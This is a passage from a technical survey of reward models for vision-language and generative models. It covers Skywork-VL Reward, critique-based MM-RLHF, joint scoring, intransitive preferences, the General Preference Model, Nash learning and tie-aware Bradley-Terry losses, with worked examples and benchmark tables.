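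Part of the measured gain could come from length, because the judges on these chat benchmarks tend to reward longer answers. When the developers trained a reward model without the length filter, the resulting policy averaged 361 tokens per answer instead of 274 and scored higher on all four chat benchmarks, reaching 76.2 on WildVision. They kept the filter anyway because, they reasoned, users don't benefit from padding. Best-of-N selection with N = 4 raised the filtered model's WildVision score from 74.6 to 77.7 while adding only nine tokens to the average answer, so length is a less likely explanation for that gain.

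The developers also propose using low scores to find bad examples in training data, such as empty answers or captions attached to the wrong image. They support this with examples but don't report an error rate. A low score could also reflect the prompt, because scores aren't comparable across prompts, and the developers found that average scores differ between task areas.

### Skywork-VL Reward

Wang and colleagues trained on about 190,000 pairs, roughly 70% of which include images. The public part came from LLaVA-Critic-113k (judged by GPT-4o), the multimodal set RLAIF-V, and 80,000 text-only pairs. After removing duplicates and pairs with ambiguous labels, they had about 200,000 left. They trained a preliminary reward model on these and used it to score the whole set. Where the chosen answer scored low, or barely above the rejected one, GPT-4o wrote a replacement. This left 150,000 pairs.

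The replacement step makes the data cleaner but may introduce new errors. The paper describes no new comparison between GPT-4o's replacement and the rejected answer, so the label depends on the assumption that GPT-4o's answer is better. The step also removes close pairs, which are error-prone but informative.

The remaining data were about 50,000 human comparisons of answers to mathematics and science problems. Skywork R1V, a VLM trained to reason at length, wrote slightly under half of the answers. For the others, one model described the image and the text-only model DeepSeek R1 solved the problem from the description. Annotators judged both the result and the reasoning.

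Training had two stages of two epochs each, an epoch being one full pass through the data. The first stage used only multimodal pairs. The second added the text-only pairs at a tenth of the learning rate. Here are the results on VL-RewardBench, in per cent:

| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IXC-2.5-Reward, original report | 84.7 | 62.5 | 62.9 | 65.8 | 70.0 |
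| IXC-2.5-Reward, rerun by Wang and colleagues | 80.3 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 66.0 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 73.1 | 69.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 43.4 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 48.0 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 | 65.8 | 62.4 |

Skywork-VL Reward beats its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, by 25 points overall. None of that gain comes from reasoning, where it scored 61.0% and the backbone 63.0%, despite the 50,000 human comparisons. IXC-2.5-Reward has a higher macro average than Skywork-VL Reward because it does very well on the 183 general pairs, while Skywork-VL Reward has the higher overall score because it does better on hallucination, which makes up most of the benchmark.

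Both systems trained on RLAIF-V, which overlaps with 326 of the benchmark's pairs, and neither paper describes removing the overlap. If each model got every overlapping pair right, its accuracy on the rest would be about 64% for Skywork-VL Reward and about 54% for IXC-2.5-Reward. These are worst cases, but they make it quite uncertain how much of the lead over GPT-4o would hold on unseen pairs. On RewardBench, the text-only benchmark, the two models average 90.1% and 88.1% respectively across its four categories, so they still judge text well after the addition of images.

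Wang and colleagues also report some raw scores. In one example, two answers to a geometry problem both reach the correct area of π/4, but the second repeatedly expresses doubt and repeats the word "wait". The first scores 5.86 and the second −15.5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives odds of nearly two billion to one in favor of the first. The order may well be right, but no set of annotators could justify those odds, so the gap is far too large to read as a preference probability.

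For training, they used the reward model to build preference data for mixed preference optimisation (MPO), which fine-tunes a model on preference pairs prepared in advance. A reasoning VLM trained this way improved from 69.2% to 73.5% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics problems with images. Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct as the judge instead gave 71.2%. Using InternVL3-8B gave 71.8%, so a VLM with no reward head produced more than half of the improvement. The result is weak evidence of how well the reward model would hold up against a policy that is learning to exploit it, because this was not online reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores new answers as the policy changes.

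### A critique before the score

*MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) introduces a reward model that learns from human annotators' rankings and the reasons they wrote for them in the MM-RLHF dataset. An ordinary Bradley-Terry loss uses only the rankings. The reward model keeps the VLM's language-modeling head and adds a scoring head beside it. Given a question and one answer, the model first writes a critique, and the scoring head then uses the question, answer and critique to produce a score.

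The training loss is the sum of the usual language-model loss, which makes the words of the reference critique more probable, and the Bradley-Terry loss on the two scores. To compute the scores during training, Zhang and colleagues supply the reference critiques rather than the model's own, which is called teacher forcing. The model's own critiques are poor early in training, and a scoring head that relied on them would learn from noise. Annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4o to expand them into the reference critiques without adding new claims.

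The test set consisted of 170 pairs from the same dataset. All the versions below started from the VLM LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

| Version | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Score only, no critique training | 75% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' own notes | 79% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% |
| Same model, given reference critiques when scoring | 93% |

Learning to write critiques raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, though with so few pairs, this amounts to only 17 of them. Accuracy on long answers rose from 70% to 100%, but accuracy on short answers fell from 79% to 71%. A short factual answer may leave little to discuss, and a mistaken critique could then mislead the scoring head. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from bad critiques rather than bad scoring. Sampling several critiques and averaging their scores made the results worse, because an occasional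 inaccurate critique affected the average.

On VL-RewardBench, the model's three category scores average 51%, well below IXC-2.5-Reward and Skywork-VL Reward. Zhang and colleagues don't report the score-only version on that benchmark, so we can't tell whether the critiques helped there. The model outputs a scalar score trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, but it must first generate text, as a generative verifier does.

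### When the candidates are images

The same loss can train a model to score generated images. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3, for example, learn from people's choices between images made from the same prompt. Suppose the prompt x is "a red bicycle against a white wall" and the annotator prefers image A to image B. The model processes the prompt with each image separately, and the margin in the loss is r(x, A) − r(x, B).

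*Omni-Reward* uses a single Bradley-Terry loss for text, image and video candidates, with the VLM MiniCPM-o-2.6 as the backbone. About 70,000 of the 317,000 training pairs compare generated images, and most of those come from HPDv2, a dataset of human preferences. The developers froze the vision and audio encoders and trained the language model and the reward head.

The two runs for the bicycle have the same text and different visual tokens, unlike the runs for the traffic-light question, where only the answers differ. All the evidence for preferring A therefore has to pass through the vision encoder. If a frozen encoder gives almost identical features to a bicycle with a normal wheel and one with a bent wheel, the head has almost no information to distinguish them.

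*Omni-Reward* also lets the user state a criterion, which the model receives as an instruction alongside the prompt. Its score is then r(c, x, y), where c is the criterion, such as realism or faithfulness to the prompt. For the training data, the developers had GPT-4o write criteria that favoured one candidate in an existing pair, and three other models checked that the criterion and label agreed. This produced 69,000 of the pairs. The more realistic of two images can therefore score higher under one criterion and the more faithful one under another, which a single fixed score doesn't allow.

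### The cost of scoring N candidates

A scalar reward model scores N answers in N forward passes, each a single run of the network over a complete sequence, and generates no text. A generative verifier that produces written reasoning also has to process its input, then run the network again for each token it generates, because each token depends on the ones before it. Generating 200 tokens of reasoning therefore adds about 200 sequential steps. A verifier that outputs only a yes or no takes about as much computation as a scalar model, so the saving comes from skipping the reasoning rather than from the reward head.

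Scalar scoring still repeats computation when the candidates share an image. If the photograph and question take up 1,000 tokens and each of eight answers takes up 200, eight separate passes process 9,600 tokens, of which 8,000 are copies of the photograph and question. *You Only Judge Once* avoids this repetition by placing all the answers in one sequence, about 2,600 tokens long in this example, with a separator between them, and reading a score at the end of each answer. The training loss uses Luce's formula to convert the scores into probabilities for a single choice among N answers.

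On an Nvidia H100 processor, scoring four answers together was about twice as fast as scoring them separately for images, and up to 3.9 times as fast for video. The speedup is larger for video because visual tokens make up more of the sequence. A system could make separate scoring faster by storing the language model's calculations for the photograph and question and reusing them for all eight answers, since those calculations don't depend on the answer that follows.

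With joint scoring, each answer's score can depend on the answers before it, which makes position bias possible again. The developers shuffle the answer order in training to counter this. The effect of joint scoring on accuracy varied with the backbone. With the same 73,000 training examples, joint scoring averaged 64.8% across six benchmarks on Molmo2-4B, against 54.0% for separate Bradley-Terry scoring. On Qwen3-VL-4B, joint scoring averaged 65.1% and separate scoring 63.0%, but separate scoring did better on all three benchmarks of image-based answer pairs, including 67.4% against 63.6% on VL-RewardBench.

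For generated images, scoring the candidates together avoids much less repeated computation. The candidates share only a short text prompt, and the vision encoder still has to process every image.

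## The transitivity assumption and models that drop it

The usual objection to Bradley-Terry reward models is that people's preferences can form cycles, which scores can't represent. The formula also excludes many preferences that contain no cycle, and this may well be the bigger problem in practice.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

Annotators disagree, so a useful definition of transitivity must use probabilities. Let P(A beats B) be the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers A to B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A beats B) and P(B beats C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A beats C) is also at least 0.5. Majority preferences then never form a cycle. Under the same two conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A beats C) to be at least the larger of the other two probabilities.

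The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both, and it demands more than either, because odds multiply along a chain. If P(A beats B) is 0.7 and P(B beats C) is 0.6, the odds are 7 to 3 and 3 to 2. Their product is 7 to 2, so P(A beats C) has to be 0.778. Any other value breaks the model:

| P(A beats C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | No | No |
| 0.6 | Yes | No | No |
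| 0.75 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.778 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |

Thurstone's normal curve would require 0.782 instead, so switching to his model doesn't help.

The 0.6 in the second row could arise if captions A and B are identical except that B miscounts the traffic signals, while C is written in a completely different style. Annotators comparing A with B have only the count to judge, so they may agree strongly. When they compare either one with C, their taste in style dominates, and correcting the count barely changes the vote. If 95% prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 97% prefer A to C, but the real figure might be little more than 60%.

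A misfit like this doesn't necessarily change the ranking. If the true probabilities are 0.7 for A over B, 0.6 for B over C and 0.6 for A over C, and each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 0.63, 0.53 and 0.67 respectively. All three predictions are wrong, but they still rank A above B and B above C, so pairwise accuracy doesn't fall.

### A cycle of three captions

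Now suppose that annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time and C to A 70% of the time, and that a dataset contains equal numbers of the three comparisons. If d is the margin by which the model favours the more popular caption in a pair, the expected loss on that pair is

0.7 × log(1 + exp(−d)) + 0.3 × log(1 + exp(d))

The three margins, r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A), add up to zero whatever the scores are. Because the loss is a convex function of the margin d, the average loss over the three margins can't be lower than the loss at their average. Their average is zero, where the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Equal scores achieve this loss, so they are the best fit, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A model that could give each pair its own probability would predict 70% for all three and reach a loss of 0.611.

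The gradients also lead to equal scores. Each caption wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so the upward and downward gradients on its score cancel when all the scores are equal.

The model would give the same scores to three captions that annotators can't tell apart. A real network won't produce exactly equal scores, so small random variations in training will decide the order. The model agrees with 57% of the labels if the order is A, B, C, and with 43% if it is C, B, A. A judge that treats each pair separately could reach 70%.

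The harm to best-of-N selection is harder to identify. Whichever caption the system returns, 70% of annotators would have preferred one of the others. No caption is best, so rating all three equally does not lead the system to pick the wrong one.

### Consistent annotators can produce a cycle

A cycle doesn't require muddled annotators. Imagine three captions of the road junction. Caption A is correct but vague and padded. Caption B is long and full of detail, with one small mistake. Caption C is short and dense, with a serious mistake. Three annotators each apply a single criterion, and each ranks the captions with perfect consistency:

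| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Detail | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

The accuracy and brevity annotators prefer A to B, the accuracy and detail annotators prefer B to C, and the detail and brevity annotators prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical version in which three people score three answers and each answer beats the next with probability 2/3.

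Multimodal RewardBench also sets many of its labels by majority vote among three annotators. Majority voting on these captions would produce three ordinary-looking preference pairs, with no sign that the annotators used different criteria.

Many datasets couldn't show a cycle even if cycles were common in people's preferences. When each answer appears in only one pair, no three answers are compared with one another. The benchmark in *You Only Judge Once* compares eight answers with one another, but its pairs come from rankings, so they are always transitive.

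### What a fit recovers when the model is false

Training will produce scores whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what those scores mean. They show that the expected training loss splits into two parts:

expected loss = constant + average distance between the true and predicted preference probabilities

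The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities match. The constant depends only on the data, so minimising the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the true preferences. In the caption cycle, the constant is 0.611 and the distance is 0.082, which add up to the loss of 0.693.

The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly, the weights don't matter, because every distance can be zero at once. Otherwise, lowering the error on some pairs raises it on others, and the fitted model is less accurate on the rarer pairs. The next table shows this for the caption cycle, where the true probability is 70% in every column.

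| Comparisons in the data | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each | 50% | 50% | 50% | None |
| A–B and B–C four times as common as C–A | 60% | 60% | 31% | A |
| A–B and B–C only | 70% | 70% | 16% | A |
| B–C and C–A only | 16% | 70% | 70% | B |
| C–A and A–B only | 70% | 16% | 70% | C |

In the last three rows, the model fits its data perfectly, and the developer would see no sign during training that its prediction for the missing pair is badly wrong. Any of the three captions can rank first, depending on which pair is missing.

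Munos and colleagues prove a related result for the case where both answers in each pair come from the same policy. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model correctly predicts each answer's average win rate against that policy's answers, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. They also show that if the true preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry, some other policy that produces the same answers in different proportions would lead to different gaps between the answers' scores. This matters in RLHF because the policy changes during training, so a reward model fitted to the old policy's answers may no longer be the best fit for the new policy's, even if preferences haven't changed.

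A Bradley-Terry model can rank an answer below one that it usually beats, even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time, and B beats C 95% of the time. A usually beats both rivals, but B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 55%. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Bradley-Terry fit scores B highest and predicts that B beats A 61% of the time. Munos and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Bertrand and colleagues for this kind of failure in Elo ratings, the chess system that uses the same formula. Whether it counts as a failure depends on the purpose, because B is the better choice against a random rival, while A is better if the aim is to win every head-to-head vote.

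Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected answers to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, the preferences in the dataset follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The correct score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between the chosen source's probability of producing it and the rejected source's. Part of the training data for IXC-2.5-Reward comes close to meeting this condition. Transitivity in such a dataset results from how the data was collected, so it isn't evidence that people's preferences are transitive. Because the correct score also measures which source an answer probably came from, a reward model trained on such data might pick up on writing style.

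### Which judges can express a cycle

Any judge that gives each candidate one fixed number and prefers the higher number puts the candidates in order, whether or not it was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose a generative verifier reads one caption at a time, and its probability of answering "yes, this is accurate" is 0.8 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.3 for C. It prefers A to B and B to C, so it must also prefer A to C, as a reward head would.

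A pairwise judge judges each pair separately, so its verdicts can form a cycle. *You Only Judge Once* scores captions jointly, so the scores from a single run form an order. But a caption's score can depend on the other captions in the sequence, so scoring three captions two at a time, in three separate runs, could produce a cycle.

Pointwise judges can produce non-transitive preferences if they output more than one number per answer. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) have language models score text answers from 1 to 9 and keep the probability of every score. One of their methods compares two answers by the chance that a score drawn for the first exceeds a score drawn for the second. Suppose the judge is equally likely to give A a 2, 4 or 9, B a 1, 6 or 8, and C a 3, 5 or 7. Then A outscores B in five of the nine possible combinations,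 B outscores C in five, and C outscores A in five. Munos and colleagues use the same numbers to illustrate non-transitive dice.

The judge in this example reads each caption separately and still produces a cycle. Comparing the average scores would avoid the cycle, since all three averages are 5 and the captions tie. This simpler method was also just as accurate in practice, scoring 88.0% on RewardBench with GPT-4o as the judge, compared with 87.8% for the chance-of-exceeding method.

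### How often cycles occur

The classic evidence of intransitive choice in individuals comes from a 1969 study in which Amos Tversky had people choose between gambles from a series. Neighbouring gambles differed slightly in the chance of winning, and some participants ignored that difference and took the larger payout. When they compared the two ends of the series, the difference in chances was too big to ignore, and they chose the safer gamble. Later researchers have disputed how common this is. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues argued in 2011 that most such data are consistent with people whose preferences change over time but are transitive at each moment.

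In a similar series of images, each one could be slightly prettier and slightly less faithful to the prompt than the one before. An annotator might choose the prettier image in every adjacent pair but still choose the first image over the last.

Evidence from games suggests that cycles are less common than violations of the exact Bradley-Terry formula. Bertrand and colleagues conclude in their Elo paper that "Real-world games are transitive, not additive". In such games, the stronger player usually wins, but the odds don't multiply along a chain as the formula requires.

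Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured non-transitivity in language-model judges directly in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had a judge compare three models' answers, two at a time, to instructions from AlpacaEval, a text benchmark. They ran each comparison twice in each order, averaged the results, and then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences broke transitivity.

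| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, middling and weak | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| One strong, two similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Two similar, one weak | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Three similar | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time, since two of the eight possible sets of outcomes for three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo does only slightly better. Its cycles probably reflect an inability to tell the answers apart more than a consistent circular preference. GPT-4-Turbo produced far fewer cycles, and they were most common when the three models were similar, which is when a small bias or some noise can most easily flip a verdict.

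Position bias can produce a cycle on its own. If a judge picks whichever of two similar answers comes first, and it sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, it will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias is a major cause of the cycles they found, though not the only one. When they averaged the judge's preferences over all instructions and compared 20 models pairwise, they found no cycles among the models. A few appeared when they ran each comparison once, in a random order.

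None of these experiments involved images, so they don't show how often cycles occur when annotators compare pictures or when VLMs act as judges. Cycles could be more common there, because visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt often conflict. If image annotators, like GPT-4-Turbo, are most likely to produce cycles on close pairs, the filtering in Multimodal RewardBench 2 would also hide many cycles, because it removed those pairs.

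### The General Preference Model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the makers of MM-RLHF, propose the General Preference Model (GPM) in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. This reward model can represent cycles without processing two answers together. It gives each answer a short list of numbers, a vector, instead of a single score, and computes a preference from the two answers' vectors.

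The simplest version uses two numbers per answer. If the vectors have length 1, each answer is a point on a circle and has an angle θ. The probability that answer i beats answer j is

P(i beats j) = σ(sin(θᵢ − θⱼ))

If C is at 0°, B at 120° and A at 240°, then A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C and, going round the circle, C is 120° ahead of A. The sine of 120° is 0.866 and σ(0.866) is 0.704, so each caption beats the one behind it about 70% of the time. The model can represent this cycle because it gives each caption two numbers instead of a single score.

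Answers that all lie within half the circle can be ranked, since each answer beats the ones behind it. However, the odds that the first answer beats the third don't have to equal the odds that the first beats the second multiplied by the odds that the second beats the third. At angles of 160°, 80° and 0°, the first answer beats the second 73% of the time, the second beats the third 73% of the time, and the first beats the third only 58% of the time. If the vectors can have any length, setting the second number to 1 for every answer gives the Bradley-Terry model, with the first number as the score.

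More generally, a GPM vector has 2k numbers arranged in k pairs, and the model adds up a contribution from each pair. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with 2k numbers can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences among k answers. They used at most eight numbers in their experiments. A small additional layer computes a weight for each pair from the prompt. In training, they also divided the preference score by 0.1, making it ten times larger. Without the prompt weights, the 120° arrangement would then give nearly 100% instead of 70%, so the model has to learn small weights to represent a mild cycle.

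Like a scalar reward model, GPM needs one forward pass per answer. Comparing eight answers therefore takes eight passes, and the 28 pairwise comparisons are then simple arithmetic on short vectors. A model that reads answers in pairs needs 28 passes, or 56 to cover both orders. GPM also can't have position bias, because swapping two answers only changes the sign of the preference score.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPM on cyclic preferences using four datasets they built from UltraFeedback, a collection of text answers rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. GPM got 100% of the pairs right on all four datasets, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%.

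This shows that GPM can learn cycles, but it isn't evidence that people's preferences contain them. The researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, so that A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. Both models also saw the same answers in training, though in different pairs. Any fixed order gets at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so a scalar model could not have scored above 66.7%.

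The results on ordinary data are more relevant. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 text pairs and tested them on RewardBench. With Gemma-2B-it as the backbone, the Bradley-Terry model averaged 74.9%, GPM with two numbers per response averaged 80.3%, and GPM with six averaged 82.3%. The gap was smaller with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the Bradley-Terry model averaged 90.6% and the best GPM averaged 91.9%, and the Bradley-Terry model scored slightly higher on reasoning.

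It isn't clear that modeling cycles explains the gain. RewardBench tests one pair at a time, and a scalar model could in principle get every pair right. The additional numbers and prompt-dependent weights make GPM more flexible, which might help a small backbone for reasons unrelated to transitivity. The best vector size also varied by backbone, and choosing it by its RewardBench score slightly inflates GPM's results.

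Zhang and colleagues then used both models to train a Llama-3-8B policy with two algorithms, for three rounds each, and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0 against GPT-4-Turbo. Policies trained with GPM had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but they wrote longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, they had the lower win rate in 10 of the 12. In the most extreme case, the GPM policy averaged 3,249 tokens per answer and the Bradley-Terry policy 1,969. Their win rates were 41.5% and 38.6% before the correction, and 39.0% and 40.4% after it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers, though it may also just reward length more.

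### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences form a cycle, "train the policy to give the best answer" isn't a well-defined goal. Munos and colleagues replace it with one that always has a solution. They first train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

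π* = the policy π that maximises its lowest win probability against any rival π′

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and the preference model determines the winner. Neither player can do better by switching policies.

In the caption cycle, a policy that always gives A loses 70% of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that picks among the three captions with equal probability, as in rock-paper-scissors, can't lose on average. Against it, a policy that always gives C is compared with C, A and B a third of the time each and wins 50%, 70% and 30% of those comparisons, which averages to 50%. The average is the same for a policy that always gives A or always gives B.

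Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy also serves a divided population better. In their example, the combined preferences of three groups form a cycle among three answers. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the Nash policy gives two of the answers 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model gives one answer a very slightly higher score, and a policy that maximises the score will give that answer every time. A tiny shift in the population can switch it to a different answer.

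The contrast is weaker in real RLHF because training penalizes drift from the reference policy. The scores in this example are about 0.03, 0 and −0.03. If the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability and the penalty weight λ is 1, the trained policy gives each answer between 32% and 35% of the time, which is about as even as the Nash policy. With λ at 0.01, it gives the top answer 96% of the time. The example is therefore a more convincing argument against very weak penalties than against scalar rewards.

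Another of their examples has no cycle and follows Bradley-Terry exactly. Three answers have scores of 0, log 2 and log 9, and the policy is constrained to give the worst answer exactly twice as often as the best. Under this constraint, the policy with the highest average score gives the worst answer two-thirds of the time and the best answer one-third. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a lower average score but beats it 50.5% of the time. Maximising the average score is therefore a different goal from maximising the chance of winning, though the difference here is tiny.

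A policy that keeps training to beat its latest version can cycle forever, from A to C to B and back to A, without reaching the equilibrium. The Nash-MD algorithm avoids this by training the policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. At each step it raises the probability of answers that tend to beat the blend. Munos and colleagues prove that, for a version of the game with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the current policy converges to the equilibrium, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them after T steps is at most proportional to 1/T. The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate probability for each answer and doesn't cover the neural-network version.

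In the neural-network version, each update needs one answer from the policy and one from the blend. Generating the blend's answer requires running both the current and the reference policy for every token. The preference model then reads both answers together, whereas a scalar reward model would need only one.

The experiments used a text task in which policies summarised Reddit posts and the language model PaLM 2 Large judged the summaries. The best Nash-MD policy beat the RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. Other settings did worse, and a policy that trained only against the reference policy beat RLHF 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues say they weren't trying to show that either method is better. The two methods relied on different learned judges, whose quality may differ, and the researchers didn't tune the settings heavily.

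The results include a cycle. The self-play policy beat one of the Nash-MD policies 50.1% of the time, that policy beat the RLHF policy 50.1% of the time, and the RLHF policy beat self-play 51.1% of the time. With margins that small, the cycle may well be due to chance.

### The case for keeping Bradley-Terry

These alternatives may solve a rare problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, the stronger judge's preferences were transitive on more than 90% of instructions, and its cycles disappeared after averaging over instructions. If a judge's cycles come from position bias or random errors, a pairwise preference model trained on its verdicts may learn those mistakes along with real preferences. The Bradley-Terry model averages these mistakes out, which may be a strength.

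Xu and colleagues found that ranking models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave different orders for different opponents, so they compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The scores were a useful summary even though the judge's preferences weren't fully transitive, partly because every pair of models was compared equally often.

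Reward-model training rarely has such balanced data, and the case for Bradley-Terry is weakest without it. Whenever the odds don't multiply as Bradley-Terry assumes, the fit depends on which answers the annotators compared, even if the preferences contain no cycle. A preference model that takes both answers as input estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other, and that probability doesn't depend on which pairs were sampled. With limited data, its estimates will still be less reliable for kinds of pairs that are rare in the training set. Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes would help either kind of model.

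GPM is the easier alternative to justify, because it needs little more compute than a scalar model and its gain on the smaller backbone was substantial. Nash learning requires a different training procedure and has less supporting evidence. For images, a sensible first step would be to measure the problem by having annotators compare all three pairs among three images from the same prompt. Three votes per pair would be far too few. Even if the other two probabilities were known exactly, it would take about 30 votes on the third pair to distinguish 0.6 from the 0.778 that Bradley-Terry requires in the first example.

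## Ties, unequal label strength and disagreeing annotators

Even when people's preferences are transitive, a single label can be misleading training data for a reward model. An annotator who sees no difference between two images may still have to pick one, and the label is the same whether a preference is slight or strong. The label also doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because they were unsure or because they wanted different things. Most remedies need extra information from the annotators.

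### Adding ties to the model

The standard loss requires a winner and a loser, so it is undefined for tied pairs. Developers can discard these pairs or force annotators to choose, but a forced choice is close to a coin toss. They can also count a tie as half a win for each side. This pulls the two scores together without adding parameters, but the model still can't predict how often annotators will call a tie.

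P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper extended the model in 1967 by adding one number, a threshold θ greater than 1:

P(A preferred) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B))

P(B preferred) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + θ exp(r_A))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) exp(r_A) exp(r_B) / [(exp(r_A) + θ exp(r_B)) × (exp(r_B) + θ exp(r_A))]

The three probabilities add up to 1, and setting θ to 1 gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With d = r_A − r_B, the first line is σ(d − log θ). In terms of the noisy impressions described earlier, the annotator now names a winner only if one impression exceeds the other by more than log θ.

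With θ = 5 and equal scores, each side wins with probability 1/6 and a tie has probability 24/36, or 2/3. As A's lead grows, the probabilities change like this:

| Margin d | A preferred | Tie | B preferred | A preferred, standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 47.3% | 48.5% | 4.3% | 81.8% |
| 3.0 | 80.1% | 18.9% | 1.0% | 95.3% |

For a tied pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to d is P(A preferred) − P(B preferred), so each update moves the scores closer until they are equal. For a pair with a winner, the update strength is 1 minus the winner's probability. At a margin of 1.5, this is 0.53, compared with 0.18 under the standard loss, so training pushes clear winners further ahead. The method needs a "tie" option for annotators and a value for θ.

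Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used it for VideoReward, a reward model for generated video built on Qwen2-VL-2B. Annotators labelled 182,000 pairs of videos, choosing a winner or a tie separately for visual quality, motion quality and match to the text. The researchers set θ to 5 by experiment. (Their printed formula for A winning has θ on the wrong term, which would cap A's chance at one in five.)

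*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also sets the threshold to 5. Its reward model scores the compressed representation inside a video generator without decoding the video first.

Both groups compared the tie-aware loss with the standard one. When ties count, the model has to predict a win, a loss or a tie, with a tie predicted if the two scores are close enough. Liu and colleagues choose the cutoff that gives the highest accuracy on the test labels, which somewhat inflates every model's result. The table gives accuracy in per cent on VideoGen-RewardBench, except for results marked GenAI-Bench, which has older and shorter videos.

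| Model and test | Ties counted: standard | Ties counted: tie-aware | Ties excluded: standard | Ties excluded: tie-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, visual quality | 52.3 | 60.5 | 77.1 | 76.3 |
| VideoReward, motion quality | 59.4 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| VideoReward, match to text | 53.1 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| VideoReward, overall | 61.2 | 61.5 | 72.6 | 73.4 |
| VideoReward, GenAI-Bench | 47.7 | 48.3 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
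| Reward Lightning, overall | 71.9 | 72.2 | 85.9 | 86.6 |
| Reward Lightning, GenAI-Bench | 56.4 | 59.9 | 76.7 | 78.4 |

(The column headings in Cheng and colleagues' comparison are the reverse of those in their main results. The table above follows the main results.)

The large gains are in visual and motion quality when ties are counted. Random scores reach 59.1% on motion quality because the best cutoff for them is to call every pair a tie. The standard model ranks 73.5% of the decided pairs correctly but reaches only 59.4% with ties counted, so its margins are a poor guide to which pairs people consider equal.

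Accuracy on decided pairs changes by about a point or less in most rows, and for VideoReward it sometimes falls. So the tie-aware loss probably does little for best-of-N selection, but it may help in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward gap matters. Part of the gain may come from the tied pairs, since the standard loss has no term for them.

Ties are defined differently in the two datasets. Liu and colleagues' annotators declared ties directly. For many of their pairs, Cheng and colleagues derived ties from scores. Five annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 on three criteria, with visual quality given half the weight of each of the other two, and a total difference of 1 or less counted as a tie. A one-point lead in motion alone is therefore a win, while the same lead in visual quality is a tie.

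### Recording how strong a preference is

The simplest way to separate a landslide from a close call is to keep the vote counts. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the loss

−q log σ(d) − (1 − q) log σ(−d)

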